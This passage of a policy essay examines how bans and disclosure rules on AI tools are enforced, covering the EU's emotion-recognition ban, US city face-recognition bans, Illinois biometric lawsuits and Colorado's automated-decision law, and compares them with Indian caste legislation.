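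The legal risk of publishing a ratio may now be lower. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by a former head of the federal agency for equal employment, describes the Trump administration's attack on civil rights provisions covering practices with unequal effects. If that attack succeeds, employers will have less to fear from federal investigators, though applicants could still use a published ratio in a private lawsuit. Employers should then be a little more willing to publish, but also a little more willing to keep a biased tool.

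The punishment view cannot easily explain why 18 employers in the sample posted audits when there had been no enforcement actions and the chance of a fine was probably well below 4%. Some firms are cautious by habit or want a good reputation, and audit firms have an interest in selling audits to employers that may not need them.

The view that bans fail when they outrun custom explains this case less well. Acemoglu and Jackson's model predicts good compliance with a rule that asks for only a small change, and Local Law 144 asked employers to measure and disclose bias, not to stop discriminating. Kahan would expect officials to enforce a fine as mild as $500, but they did not. Custom may explain why personnel staff and software vendors, who know how employers use the tools, did not report them. It cannot explain why applicants did not complain, since they could not see the practice and so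 could not have judged it normal.

If the law had changed custom without being enforced, employers would have dropped screening tools because they thought other people now disapproved of them. The best evidence for this is that some employers did give up automated screening, but according to the reports, they mostly wanted to avoid the cost of the audits. Perhaps a few lawyers did begin to treat an unaudited tool as something a respectable company doesn't use. There is no sign of the magnet effect, in which the threat of going to court wins people better terms in private, because applicants who don't know about the software can't threaten anyone over it.

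The fourth explanation correctly predicts that a law will fail when the people it protects are scattered and unorganised and have no right to sue over a violation. In 2025, by contrast, DCWP used the city's law on work schedules to win $38.9 million from Starbucks, in the largest worker protection settlement in New York's history. A barista knows when a manager has changed a shift and can compare notes with colleagues, whereas rejected applicants never meet each other.

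But rejected applicants don't stay silent from the fear of retaliation that Ambedkar described, since they have no job at that company to lose. If dependence on employers were what kept people from complaining, New York should have received many complaints. But applicants who didn't know that a program had rejected them had little basis for a complaint, and only the employer, who also decided whether the law applied, had a duty to tell them.

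## European bans on AI uses and American city bans on police face recognition

New York's hiring law lets employers keep their software if they meet certain conditions. An outright ban looks easier to enforce, because nobody has to judge whether an audit was good enough. The European Union has banned several uses of AI outright, and a number of American cities have forbidden their police to use face recognition. The rules for enforcing the European bans did not apply for the first eighteen months, so there is very little evidence of how well employers obey them. More is known about the city bans, because journalists obtained police records that showed violations. Those bans are difficult to enforce because the police, who would normally deal with lawbreaking, were the ones violating them.

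### What the EU forbids at work

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act originally banned eight practices, including selling or using AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track whether employees are angry. The guide explains that such systems are often unreliable because people express emotions so differently, and that the ban is meant to address the imbalance of power between employers and workers.

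The Act exempts systems used for medical or safety reasons. The ban also covers only conclusions drawn from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as the voice or face. *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner*, guidance from Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, therefore excludes analysis of written text from the ban. The agency's one-page summary, *Forbudt brug af AI*, adds that tiredness and pain are not emotions, and that employers may record movements and facial expressions.

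| What the software does | Position under the emotion recognition ban |
|---|---|
| Tells a supervisor that a call-centre worker sounds angry | Forbidden |
| Rates the tone of a worker's typed messages | Outside the ban, because text is not biometric data |
| Detects that a driver is falling asleep | Outside the ban, because tiredness is not an emotion |
| Records that a cashier is smiling | Outside the ban, if it draws no conclusion about feelings |
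| Concludes that the cashier is happy | Forbidden |
| Tells the company that a customer sounds angry | Allowed, but subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems |

Some of these distinctions are hard for an outsider to check. A program that reports a smile may use the same camera and similar analysis as one that reports happiness. In call centres, one program often monitors both sides of a conversation, as Scott (2026) pointed out in the trade article *EU AI Act Shock*. The company can lawfully analyse the customer's voice but not the employee's, so whether it obeys the ban may depend on a setting that only its managers can see.

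However, the EU ban has an advantage over New York's law because it applies to vendors as well as employers. A regulator can read a vendor's brochure without entering a workplace. If the brochure advertises a product that detects employees' moods from their voices, the vendor may already be breaking the law by selling it in Europe.

The maximum fine is €35 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 7% of that turnover. On Becker's reasoning, an employer that gains €350,000 a year from a forbidden tool should give it up if the yearly chance of a €35 million fine is above 1%. If the likely fine is a tenth of that, the chance has to be above 10%. Either level of enforcement would be hard for a new authority to achieve, and impossible for one that does not yet have the power to act.

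### Eighteen months without enforcement rules

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, dates enforcement to August 2025 instead. The dates probably differ because the Act's provisions on fines took effect a year before those on market surveillance. The forum reported in early 2026 that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. Several websites described enforcement cases from those months, but the Commission's account does not support them.

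Member states were supposed to appoint their authorities by August 2025. In May 2026 the Commission wrote that they were still appointing them. Denmark was an exception, passing its implementing law in May 2025, before any other member state, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*.

Even a country that acts promptly may divide enforcement among several agencies. Denmark's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* makes the digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, responsible for five of the eight bans, including the one on emotion recognition. The data protection authority is responsible for two others, and the court administration handles part of the supervision. Ireland's government proposed in February 2026 to give the workplace ban to the Workplace Relations Commission. Workers should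 find an employment body more easily than a technology regulator, and it will know how employers treat people who complain. It may know much less about software, and the New York agency used that same lack of knowledge as an excuse.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual and intimate content or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and carries the same maximum fine as the EU's older AI bans.

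Lawmakers noticed this gap before the Commission's review appeared. The review was due in August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission was promising it for April, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. By then, lawmakers and governments were already pushing for a ban on sexual deepfakes, and they reached a political agreement on 7 May, thirteen days before the review appeared. Victims of a fake nude image often find out because somebody circulates it, and they can show it to a journalist or a member of parliament. An employee who gets a low mood score based on her voice may not know that the score exists, and she has nothing similar to show.

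### What an absence of cases shows

The Commission's review concluded that there was a "lack of practical experience" with the bans. The Portuguese government's summary, digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), refers more specifically to an absence of reported breaches. That wording is easy to misread as evidence of compliance, which the Commission did not claim.

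For other evidence, the Commission examined 3,791 incidents from a database that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles largely from media reports. About 30% seemed relevant enough for closer analysis. Roughly two-thirds of those, or about 760, either fell under Article 5 or were close enough to raise the question of whether it should cover them. The practices that Article 5 already appeared to cover included emotion recognition at work.

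These 760 incidents cannot all be counted as breaches of the bans, because many took place outside Europe and the summaries were often too short to classify. The bans also applied only in the last four months of the period, which ran from January 2024 to May 2025. Still, the database suggests that the forbidden practices exist somewhere, and that searching news reports can find examples even when there are no official cases.

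What can we infer from the missing cases? The number of recorded breaches should be roughly

breaches × chance that someone notices × chance that they complain × chance that an authority records the complaint

Where no authority is ready to receive complaints, almost no cases will appear, whether fifty European employers use forbidden tools or five thousand do. The lack of cases before August 2026 therefore doesn't help us tell whether use of these tools was rare or common.

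From now on, an absence of complaints will be stronger evidence of compliance, but how much stronger depends on the other steps. Suppose an authority is operating and each breach has a 2% chance of leading to a recorded complaint within a year. If 500 employers were breaking the law, a year without complaints would be almost impossible. If the chance were 0.1%, as it might well be when workers can't see the software, the probability of a year without complaints would be 61%, even with 500 violators. An authority therefore has to know how visible a practice is before it can treat a lack of complaints as reassuring.

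The lack of evidence has already influenced policy. Several of those the Commission consulted wanted it to extend the ban on emotion recognition to sensitive areas such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need, because it lacked empirical evidence that the rules for high-risk systems would fail to protect people there. But those rules did not yet apply, so nobody could have produced such evidence. The Commission flagged the subject for further consideration, which is reasonable for a first review. But if authorities do not look for violations, the next review may have the same reason to wait.

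Inspections are the obvious solution. In September 2026, Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, which included the telemarketing industry. This was a sensible place to start because telephone sales staff spend their day producing the voice recordings that such software needs.

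A small round of inspections can miss many violations. Suppose an authority chooses 30 call centres at random, inspects them thoroughly and finds no forbidden tools. The true share of call centres with such tools could still plausibly be as high as 10%, since at that rate all 30 would be clean about 4% of the time. The inspections would be far better evidence than a year without complaints, but they would not show that the practice had disappeared.

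### Whether vendors and employers gave up the tools

There is little evidence of how companies reacted. In an April 2026 article, Scott claimed that many vendors of call-centre software were still selling emotion recognition for use on employees in Europe, that a handful had quietly removed it from their European products, and that some were calling it "expression detection" in the hope that regulators would accept the distinction. The article names no vendors and gives no counts. Scott also predicted a major enforcement case before the end of the year, but this is a guess.

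All three reactions are plausible. Renaming is the most interesting because the ban encourages it. A vendor that stops labelling a face "happy" and reports only a smile may have changed its product enough to comply, even if every supervisor still concludes that the employee is happy. Employees probably gain nothing from this change. Regulators would have to examine how employers use the output, because they can learn very little from the feature's name.

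Some of the better-documented withdrawals came before companies faced fines under the Article 5 ban. HireVue, an American company that sells software for video interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. A privacy group had complained about the company to federal regulators, and HireVue said the visual analysis added little to its predictions. In June 2022 Microsoft said it would retire a feature meant to infer emotions from faces, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are. These cases suggest that criticism can make a company drop a product it does not much need, but they are weaker evidence about vendors whose main selling point is emotion recognition.

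European regulators had also acted against related practices under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that predates the AI Act and still applies alongside it. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority used the GDPR to fine Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then roughly €700,000, for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer service calls. An employer could therefore have faced a penalty for using AI to read its workers' emotions during the eighteen months when the new ban had no enforcement rules. Because the GDPR already carried this risk, it is hard to credit the AI Act with every withdrawal since 2025.

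### Borrowed searches in San Francisco and Austin

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using face recognition. Its ordinance also forbids them to use information that others obtained with the technology. Austin, Texas, adopted its ban the following year.

In May 2024 the journalist Douglas MacMillan reported in the *Washington Post* that officers in both cities had asked other agencies to run face recognition searches for them. San Francisco's police had made at least five such requests since the ban. None produced a match, according to a summary the department gave the city's legislators. In Austin, officers received the results of at least thirteen searches from police in Leander, a nearby town, and some seemed to have found the suspect. When one officer saw the pictures, he wrote back "That's him!" The man was later charged with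 aggravated assault.

Both departments said they had not authorised the searches. San Francisco's spokesman acknowledged that the requests violated the ordinance but would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone. The city imposed no consequences on the department. Austin's police said they would review their cases for possible violations.

In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, people who break a law are safest when they deal with partners who do the same thing, which helps explain why these requests stayed hidden. Austin's ban did not apply to an officer in Leander, who was free to use face recognition and probably saw the request as an ordinary favour between police departments. The officer, the only outsider who knew about the search, therefore had no reason to report it.

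The bans did have some effect. New York's police, who face no such ban, reported 9,850 requests for face recognition searches in 2019. At the same rate per resident, San Francisco's police would have made about 1,000 a year, but they are known to have made only five in about four years. The real number may be higher, since the count depends on what the department found and disclosed, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to match New York's rate.

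San Francisco was also an easy case. Its police said in 2019 that they were not using face recognition and had stopped testing it two years earlier. The ban mostly prevented them from adopting a new practice, which is much easier than making them give up an entrenched one. This is perhaps the best argument for banning a use of AI early, although early bans rely on weaker evidence of harm.

### Live alerts in New Orleans

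The violations in New Orleans were more serious. The city council banned face recognition in December 2020 but relaxed the ban in July 2022, when violent crime was high. Police could then use it to identify a specific suspect in a violent crime. They had to send a still image to trained examiners at a state centre and report their searches to the council. The ordinance did not let them use the technology to watch people in public places.

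In May 2025 MacMillan and Aaron Schaffer reported in the *Washington Post* that the police had relied for two years on a different system, run by a private non-profit group called Project NOLA. The group had more than 200 cameras with face recognition around the city. Its software compared passers-by with a list of wanted people. When it found a possible match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones.

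Project NOLA said its face recognition cameras had contributed to at least 34 arrests since early 2023. The reporters identified at least four people whom police had charged only with non-violent crimes. In most of the arrests for which the police supplied detailed records, officers had not mentioned face recognition in their reports. None of the cases appeared in the department's required reports to the council.

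The permitted method had been much less productive. *Politico* examined its first months in 2023 and found fewer than twenty requests and one arrest. An officer who used it had to fill in a request, wait for an examiner and probably get nothing useful. The app required only a glance at a phone, so the officer hardly had to decide to break the rule. A ban is easier to keep when people must seek out the banned tool than when somebody else supplies it free.

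The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, told the *Post* that she had paused the alerts in April 2025 after a captain identified them as a possible problem. She wrote to Project NOLA that the alerts had to stay off until she was sure they met the legal requirements. She also ordered a review of how many officers had used them, how many arrests had followed and how often the matches were wrong.

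In May 2025 ten men escaped from the New Orleans jail, and Project NOLA's cameras spotted two of them in the French Quarter, which gave supporters of the cameras a strong example. State police, whom the city ordinance does not bind, caught one of the two soon afterwards. In June 2025 the council was considering an ordinance that would allow live face recognition. The discovery of a violation had thus led the council to debate legalizing the practice, much as a gradualist would expect when a rule is stricter than its enforcers want.

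The case for changing the law deserves serious consideration, since residents may reasonably prefer more surveillance if it catches dangerous people. But the council needed accurate reports to decide this, and for two years the reports had left out the method the police were using. Because the council did not know about the method, it could not compare the arrests with the mistakes.

### Who can see, complain and act

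The European and American bans differ in how a violation comes to light and who then has to deal with it.

| | Emotion recognition at work in the EU | Face recognition by police in the three cities |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see a violation | The vendor and the employer's managers, and sometimes the worker | The officers, the agency or group that helps them, and anyone who obtains the records |
| Who may complain | Any affected person, and any other person or organisation | Residents and suspects, although a suspect may not know about the search |
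| Who must act | A national authority outside the company | The police leadership first, then the city government or a court |

Workers may notice software that tells them to sound more cheerful, but not a score that only their supervisor sees. Journalists usually cannot demand a private company's emails to find out about such a score. American police departments, by contrast, have to release many of their records under public records laws, and the *Post* used such requests in Austin. These requests reveal a face recognition search only if the records mention it. When officers leave face recognition out of their reports, even the suspect's lawyer may not know to ask about it. In New Orleans, the reporters could also use social media posts in which Project NOLA advertised its part in arrests.

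The Future of Privacy Forum notes that European authorities may act on a complaint from any person or legal entity, or on their own initiative. A trade union could therefore complain on behalf of a worker who fears for her job, though it would first have to learn that the software exists. This partly answers Ambedkar's objection that a right is of little use to someone who depends on whoever violates it.

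San Francisco lets people seek a court order against violations of its surveillance ordinance. Three activists sued under this provision in 2020 over police access to a network of private cameras during protests, and they lost in the trial court in 2022. Even if a court grants such an order, it is of limited use against a face recognition search that took place months earlier.

The hardest problem with the city bans is that the police would have to punish themselves. If a company breaks the EU ban, an authority with no stake in the company's profits can investigate. When a police officer breaks a city ban, the officer writes the report, colleagues hold the other records and the chief decides on discipline. Prosecutors may want the arrest to stand. American courts generally exclude evidence when police have violated the constitution, but not usually when they have broken a city ordinance,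 so a banned face recognition search can still help win a case. In India, by contrast, police who ignored caste complaints were mostly protecting other people from punishment.

A police department's single chain of command should make such a ban easier to enforce, because a chief who wants to stop a practice can do so quickly. Kirkpatrick ordered the alerts off by email, while a European authority may have to inspect thousands of employers one by one. But the chief has to learn about the practice and want to end it. The council could rely less on the chief by getting search records directly from the agencies and groups that run the searches, and checking the department's reports against those records, which the department does not control.

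## What carries over from caste law to AI rules, and what does not

A landowner who keeps Dalits from a well and a company that screens applicants with untested software both resist a rule because the practice suits them. India's experience is a useful guide to AI rules only if the two cases also share the conditions that determine whether a ban works. They differ in several of these conditions, and some of the differences make AI rules easier to enforce while others make them harder.

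### How AI deployment differs from caste practice

A company that uses hiring software wants cheaper or better hiring, so it would have little reason to refuse a lawful method that worked equally well at the same price. A lawful substitute is less likely to satisfy the landowner, because the exclusion itself gives him his rank. This difference should make AI rules easier to enforce, since Becker's calculation fits companies better than villages. But companies can also spend their profits on lawyers and lobbyists, and the profit motive does not describe public agencies well. The New Orleans police made no money from live face recognition alerts and used them because they helped catch suspects.

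AI practices are also much newer than caste practices. San Francisco's police gave up little when the city banned face recognition, because they had never relied on it. That advantage may not last, since a company that has dismissed most of its recruiters can't easily go back to having people read every application. Discrimination cases may also become harder to win. In the United States, an employer with a good business reason for a hiring method can still lose a case if it refused a less discriminatory alternative. But *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, warns that once AI is everywhere, applicants may find it hard to argue that a method without AI would meet the employer's needs.

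AI rules are much harder to enforce than caste laws in one respect, because victims may know less about what happened to them. A Dalit woman turned away from a well knows who refused her and why, whereas a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. The applicant is more like a labourer whom an Indian farmer passes over without giving a reason. But this lack of knowledge is easier to remedy than a labourer's fear of losing his job, because a legislature can require employers to tell applicants about the software.

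India had to change conduct in hundreds of thousands of villages, while a few vendors supply much of the software that employers use. In June 2022 the US federal government sued Meta because its ad-targeting system delivered housing adverts unequally by race. Meta quickly agreed to add a second program that rebalances the results, according to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*. One lawsuit therefore changed how many landlords' adverts reached people, whereas no Indian court could change access to wells in so many villages with a single case.

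Vendors matter less when an employer builds its own tool or asks a general chatbot to rank résumés. Both are getting easier, and either may happen without any vendor knowing.

Software also leaves records, and an investigator can test it by running the same résumé through it twice with different names. Nobody can test a village council that way. But the organization using the software usually controls the records, and in New Orleans police officers left their use of face recognition out of their reports. Records help most when the law specifies what they must contain and lets an outsider see them.

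Finally, AI practice changes faster than statutes. India took 26 years after the 1989 Act to name obstruction at a well as an atrocity. The EU moved faster on sexual deepfakes, reaching political agreement in May 2026 and having a ban in force that December. The European Commission must review the list of banned practices every year, but only new legislation can change it. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses itself. The fast pace of AI helps enforcement in one way, because companies replace software every few years and can switch to a lawful version then.

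The four explanations disagree about how a rule should deal with these conditions, and lawmakers have made different choices.

| Rule | Who can bring a case under it | What it asks of vendors | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | The city | Nothing directly | Enforceable since July 2023 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | The attorney general | To document each tool's uses and limits | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
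| EU ban on emotion recognition at work | Public authorities | Not to sell systems for that use | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Public authorities | Most of the duties, including risk management | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Illinois's biometric privacy law | The people whose data a company collected | The same as any company that collects the data | In force since 2008, with lower damages since 2024 |

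### Complaints, inspections and registers

India's experience is a strong argument against waiting for complaints before enforcing AI rules. The Civil Rights Act depended on complaints, and police have almost stopped registering cases under it. The argument is stronger when software is hidden, because people can't report a violation they don't know about, even if they have nothing to fear.

India's child labour inspectors found a violation on about one visit in eighteen, and the ban still increased child work by pushing down children's wages. A rule on hiring software is unlikely to cause that harm, since an employer can't cut the pay of people it rejects. The low detection rate is more relevant, because an inspector enforcing AI rules who visits employers at random will spend much of the time at firms that don't use the software.

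Because there are few vendors, a city could get around this problem by requiring them to report which local employers have bought their hiring tools, then comparing the names with the published audits. Suppose ten vendors report 2,000 customers, of which 100 have published an audit. The agency can then ask the other 1,900 why they haven't. Some will have stopped using the tool. Others will argue that the law doesn't cover how they use it, but they will have to convince an official who can check. The reports would miss tools that employers build themselves, and vendors would object to naming their customers.

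The EU has adopted part of this idea. A vendor can decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it belongs to a category the AI Act treats as high-risk, but it must still register the system in a public EU database, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. It must also document its reasoning and show it to national authorities if they ask, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which simplified the registration form but kept the duty to register. In New York, an employer that decides the law doesn't apply can stay silent. The EU database lists products, however, so it won't show which private employers use them.

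A register also needs a definition that deployers can't easily escape. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a tool counts if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people. Software that picks 30 résumés out of 500 would qualify, even if an interview later counted for more. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, apply only when a business uses the output without human involvement. A Californian employer can therefore avoid them by having someone who understands the output review it along with other relevant information, and giving that person the power to change the decision. This review may improve decisions, or the reviewer may approve whatever the software recommends, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

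A city that relies on complaints could find out how many violations it misses by checking a random sample of employers that use hiring software. If it checked 200 and found that 60 had no audit, though nobody had complained about any of them, it would know that its complaint figures were nearly worthless as a measure of compliance. To measure deterrence, it could warn a random half of the remaining employers that inspections were coming and compare how many in each half published an audit over the next year.

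### Regulators who do nothing

Under the Atrocities Act, negligent officials can be sent to prison, but police have hardly ever used the clause. Duties without a penalty have not worked well either. State monitoring committees skipped most of their required meetings. The test complaints in Rajasthan worked better, even though no officer was punished for refusing one.

The EU's 2026 amendments set a mild deadline. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain AI systems, mainly those built by a company that also makes the underlying general-purpose model. When a national authority asks the office to act against such a system, the office has four months to say whether it will, and to give reasons if it won't. This at least creates a record of refusals. But a worker or trade union can't trigger the deadline, and the recital that describes it sets no penalty for missing it.

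The case for penalizing officials who fail to enforce a law is weaker for AI regulators than for village constables. A constable may share the landowner's view of Dalits, while an AI agency is more likely to lack staff and technical knowledge. Colorado's legislature gave its attorney general $46,190 and the equivalent of one person working two days a week for the AI law's first budget year, half of which falls before the law takes effect. Threatening that person with a fine would not produce more investigations. Police who must enforce a ban on their own practices are closer to the Indian case, because they want to keep those practices.

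External tests suit both kinds of official. New York State's Comptroller showed that they are feasible by placing calls to the city's hotline. In Rajasthan, however, the police controlled the programme and dropped the visits when the trial ended. A legislature could avoid this by assigning the tests to an auditor that the agency can't overrule and requiring results every year.

It is unknown whether an AI agency would respond as the Rajasthan police did. To find out, an auditor could send test complaints to several agencies and tell a random half of them in advance that it would publish the results. If the warned agencies handled complaints no better than the rest, the problem would probably be a lack of money or expertise, which embarrassment would not fix.

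Colorado will produce some evidence of its own. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office filed, how many companies it gave time to correct a violation and how many of those failed to correct it. This requirement expires on 1 January 2030, so the legislature is guaranteed only two reports.

### What private lawsuits achieved in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to publish a policy on how long they keep data such as fingerprints and scans of face geometry, tell people in writing that they are collecting it, and get their written consent. People can sue a company that violates their rights under the act for $1,000 if it was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose, plus lawyers' fees.

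Few people used the law in its early years. Lawsuits increased in the late 2010s, and in January 2019 the state's supreme court removed a major obstacle to suing. A mother had sued the amusement park company Six Flags for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass, and the court held that she did not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself.

Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over software that suggested names for faces in users' photographs, and a judge approved the deal in February 2021. Google later agreed to pay $100 million over a similar feature in Google Photos. Many other cases concerned time clocks that read employees' fingerprints, and workers sued the clocks' vendors as well as their employers. One vendor, Kronos, settled for about $15 million.

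In the first case to reach a jury, BNSF Railway lost to truck drivers who had scanned their fingerprints at its yards. The jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, which at $5,000 each came to $228 million. The judge later ordered a new trial on the damages, and the railway settled for $75 million.

Some companies changed their practices. In November 2021 Facebook shut down its face recognition system and deleted the face data of more than a billion people. The company cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the Illinois case was probably one cause among several. In 2024 it began testing face recognition again for the narrower purpose of detecting scam adverts. Sony doesn't sell Aibo, its robot dog that recognises faces, in Illinois. Clearview AI, which built a face recognition database from photographs on the internet, agreed in 2022 to stop offering it to most private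 businesses across the United States. That case is the clearest evidence that private lawsuits can end a practice, because the settlement itself required the change.

The statute has less effect on ordinary employers. It lets them make consent a condition of employment, so a worker who objects to the fingerprint clock can sign the form or look for another job. An employer can therefore comply fully and still scan as many fingerprints as before. The worker gains information and probably better data security, but not much choice, as Ambedkar would have expected when the person holding the right needs the job.

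Texas has a similar biometric law that only its attorney general can enforce. The legislature passed it in 2009 and set penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The state filed its first case in February 2022, against Meta, and settled it in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than twice what Facebook had paid in Illinois. A determined official can win more than private lawyers do. But Texas left the law unused for about thirteen years, and sued only after the Illinois case had exposed the practice and Facebook had announced it would stop. Penalties that come this late and depend on who holds the office do little to deter companies from collecting the data.

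Damages in Illinois could also grow absurdly large. In February 2023 the state's supreme court ruled against White Castle, a restaurant chain whose employees scanned a fingerprint to see their pay statements and use work computers. The court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe 9,500 workers more than $17 billion, though it later settled for about $9.4 million. The judges suggested that legislators address the problem, and an amendment signed in August 2024 lets each person recover damages only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way.

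A hypothetical example shows how much this changed. If an employee scans a finger at the start and end of 250 shifts a year, those scans produce 500 violations.

| | Damages per employee | Employer with 200 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Each scan counts | $500,000 | $100 million |
| One recovery per person | $1,000 | $200,000 |

Even the lower figure exceeds the cost of a set of consent forms, so a careful employer should keep complying. The limit seems to me a reasonable correction because it ties damages to the number of people affected and preserves the right to sue. If employers keep collecting consent forms when the threatened damages are hundreds of times smaller, the extreme sums were not needed to secure compliance.

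India never tried anything similar, although the Elayaperumal committee had recommended civil hearings. Most of the cases Fuchs followed ended in settlements anyway, which suggests that people will use a private remedy if the other side has something to fear.

Private lawsuits are more promising for enforcing AI rules than for enforcing caste laws in Indian villages, because a rejected applicant doesn't depend on the company. A class action also needs only one willing person, who may already have left the job, to bring a claim on behalf of thousands of people. Lawyers will pay the costs in return for a share of the money, which partly answers Tawney's objection that poor people can't use their rights.

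But the Illinois lawsuits were over practices that people could notice, while hiring software can score applicants without their knowledge. Workers knew when they pressed a finger on a time clock, and Facebook users could see the suggested names. A right to sue over a hidden score would help applicants much less unless the employer also had to reveal that the score existed. Colorado requires the employer, within thirty days of a rejection that software helped to produce, to describe the software's role in plain language and explain how to ask for its name and the kinds of data it used. The law creates no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can act if an employer sends no notice. Applicants can still use what they learn in a case under older discrimination laws.

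Illinois comes closer to combining the two. Since January 2026, its human rights law has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell employees when they use AI for purposes such as hiring. People can sue over violations after filing a charge with the state. However, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the state had postponed the detailed rules on notice.

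From 2027, researchers could compare how often employers in Illinois and Colorado disclose their software to applicants for similar jobs. More disclosure in Illinois would suggest that private lawsuits matter. The comparison would be imperfect, because national employers may send all applicants the same notice.

### Whether to bind the vendor

India's caste laws offer almost no evidence about vendors, because the practice of untouchability involves no supplier. The argument for binding vendors therefore depends on how AI reaches deployers, and the Meta case is its best support.

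American courts have begun to move in this direction without new legislation. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over forty, sued the software company Workday after more than a hundred employers using its hiring platform rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, so he suspected that no person had read the application. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers, as *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* explains. The ruling let the case go forward but did not find that Workday had discriminated. Under this ruling, one applicant could challenge a system used by many employers instead of suing each of them.

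The main objection is that a vendor doesn't control how customers use its product. A European call centre may lawfully use software to read emotions in a customer's voice, but not in an employee's. A vendor liable for every misuse might withdraw a useful product, but if only the employer were liable, the vendor could keep selling a tool that is easy to misuse.

The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes addresses this by setting different tests for vendors and users. A vendor breaks the ban if it designed the system to produce such material, or if that result is foreseeable and reproducible and the vendor has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A user breaks the ban only by trying to make the material, so an accidental image doesn't count. The same approach could work for emotion recognition. A vendor might have to disable the analysis of employees' voices by default, while an employer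 would be liable for turning it back on.

Colorado divides responsibility differently. The vendor must tell deployers what the tool is for, what kinds of data trained it, what its known limits are and how a person should review its output. If somebody sues for discrimination under existing law, the court allocates fault between vendor and deployer, but the vendor is liable only when the deployer used the tool as the vendor intended or advertised. Colorado also voids contract terms that make one side pay for the other's discrimination. Without that rule, a large vendor could use its standard contract to shift all the risk to a small employer that can't inspect the software.

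The rules are weakest for general chatbots. Colorado's law exempts a system that answers questions in ordinary language if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. A chatbot company can therefore protect itself by adding a sentence to its terms. A recruiter who uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway is probably still covered, because the recruiter intends that use, but the regulator again has to search for violators one office at a time.

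It should be fairly easy to test whether binding vendors works. Researchers could buy the same call-centre product in Europe, where the ban covers vendors, and in the United States, and compare the features. If the European version can't score employees' emotions at all, the ban has taken effect for every European customer at once. If the only difference is a setting that employers can change, regulators still have to inspect employers.

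### Phasing in or backing down

Colorado passed its first general AI law in 2024. From February 2026, it would have required companies to manage the risk of discrimination and assess the impact of their systems. Legislators then postponed the start date to 30 June 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

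Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May 2026. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

Colorado's new law is a retreat on bias, though it keeps a broad definition and adds useful notices. An employer can now satisfy every duty in the law without testing whether its software discriminates. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* describes a move away from risk management and impact assessments towards disclosure. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the law shifts attention from the technology to the results it produces. This is partly right, because the law gives people who suffer a bad result an explanation and, where "commercially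 reasonable", a human review.

Even the weaker law is still under pressure. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for at least twelve more months after the final rules appear. Attorney General Weiser's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this doesn't bind future decisions, which is fair because Weiser's term ends in January 2027. Consumer groups, including the privacy group EPIC, pressed for stronger rules at the same time. As of 20 November, the law was still due to start on 1 January 2027.

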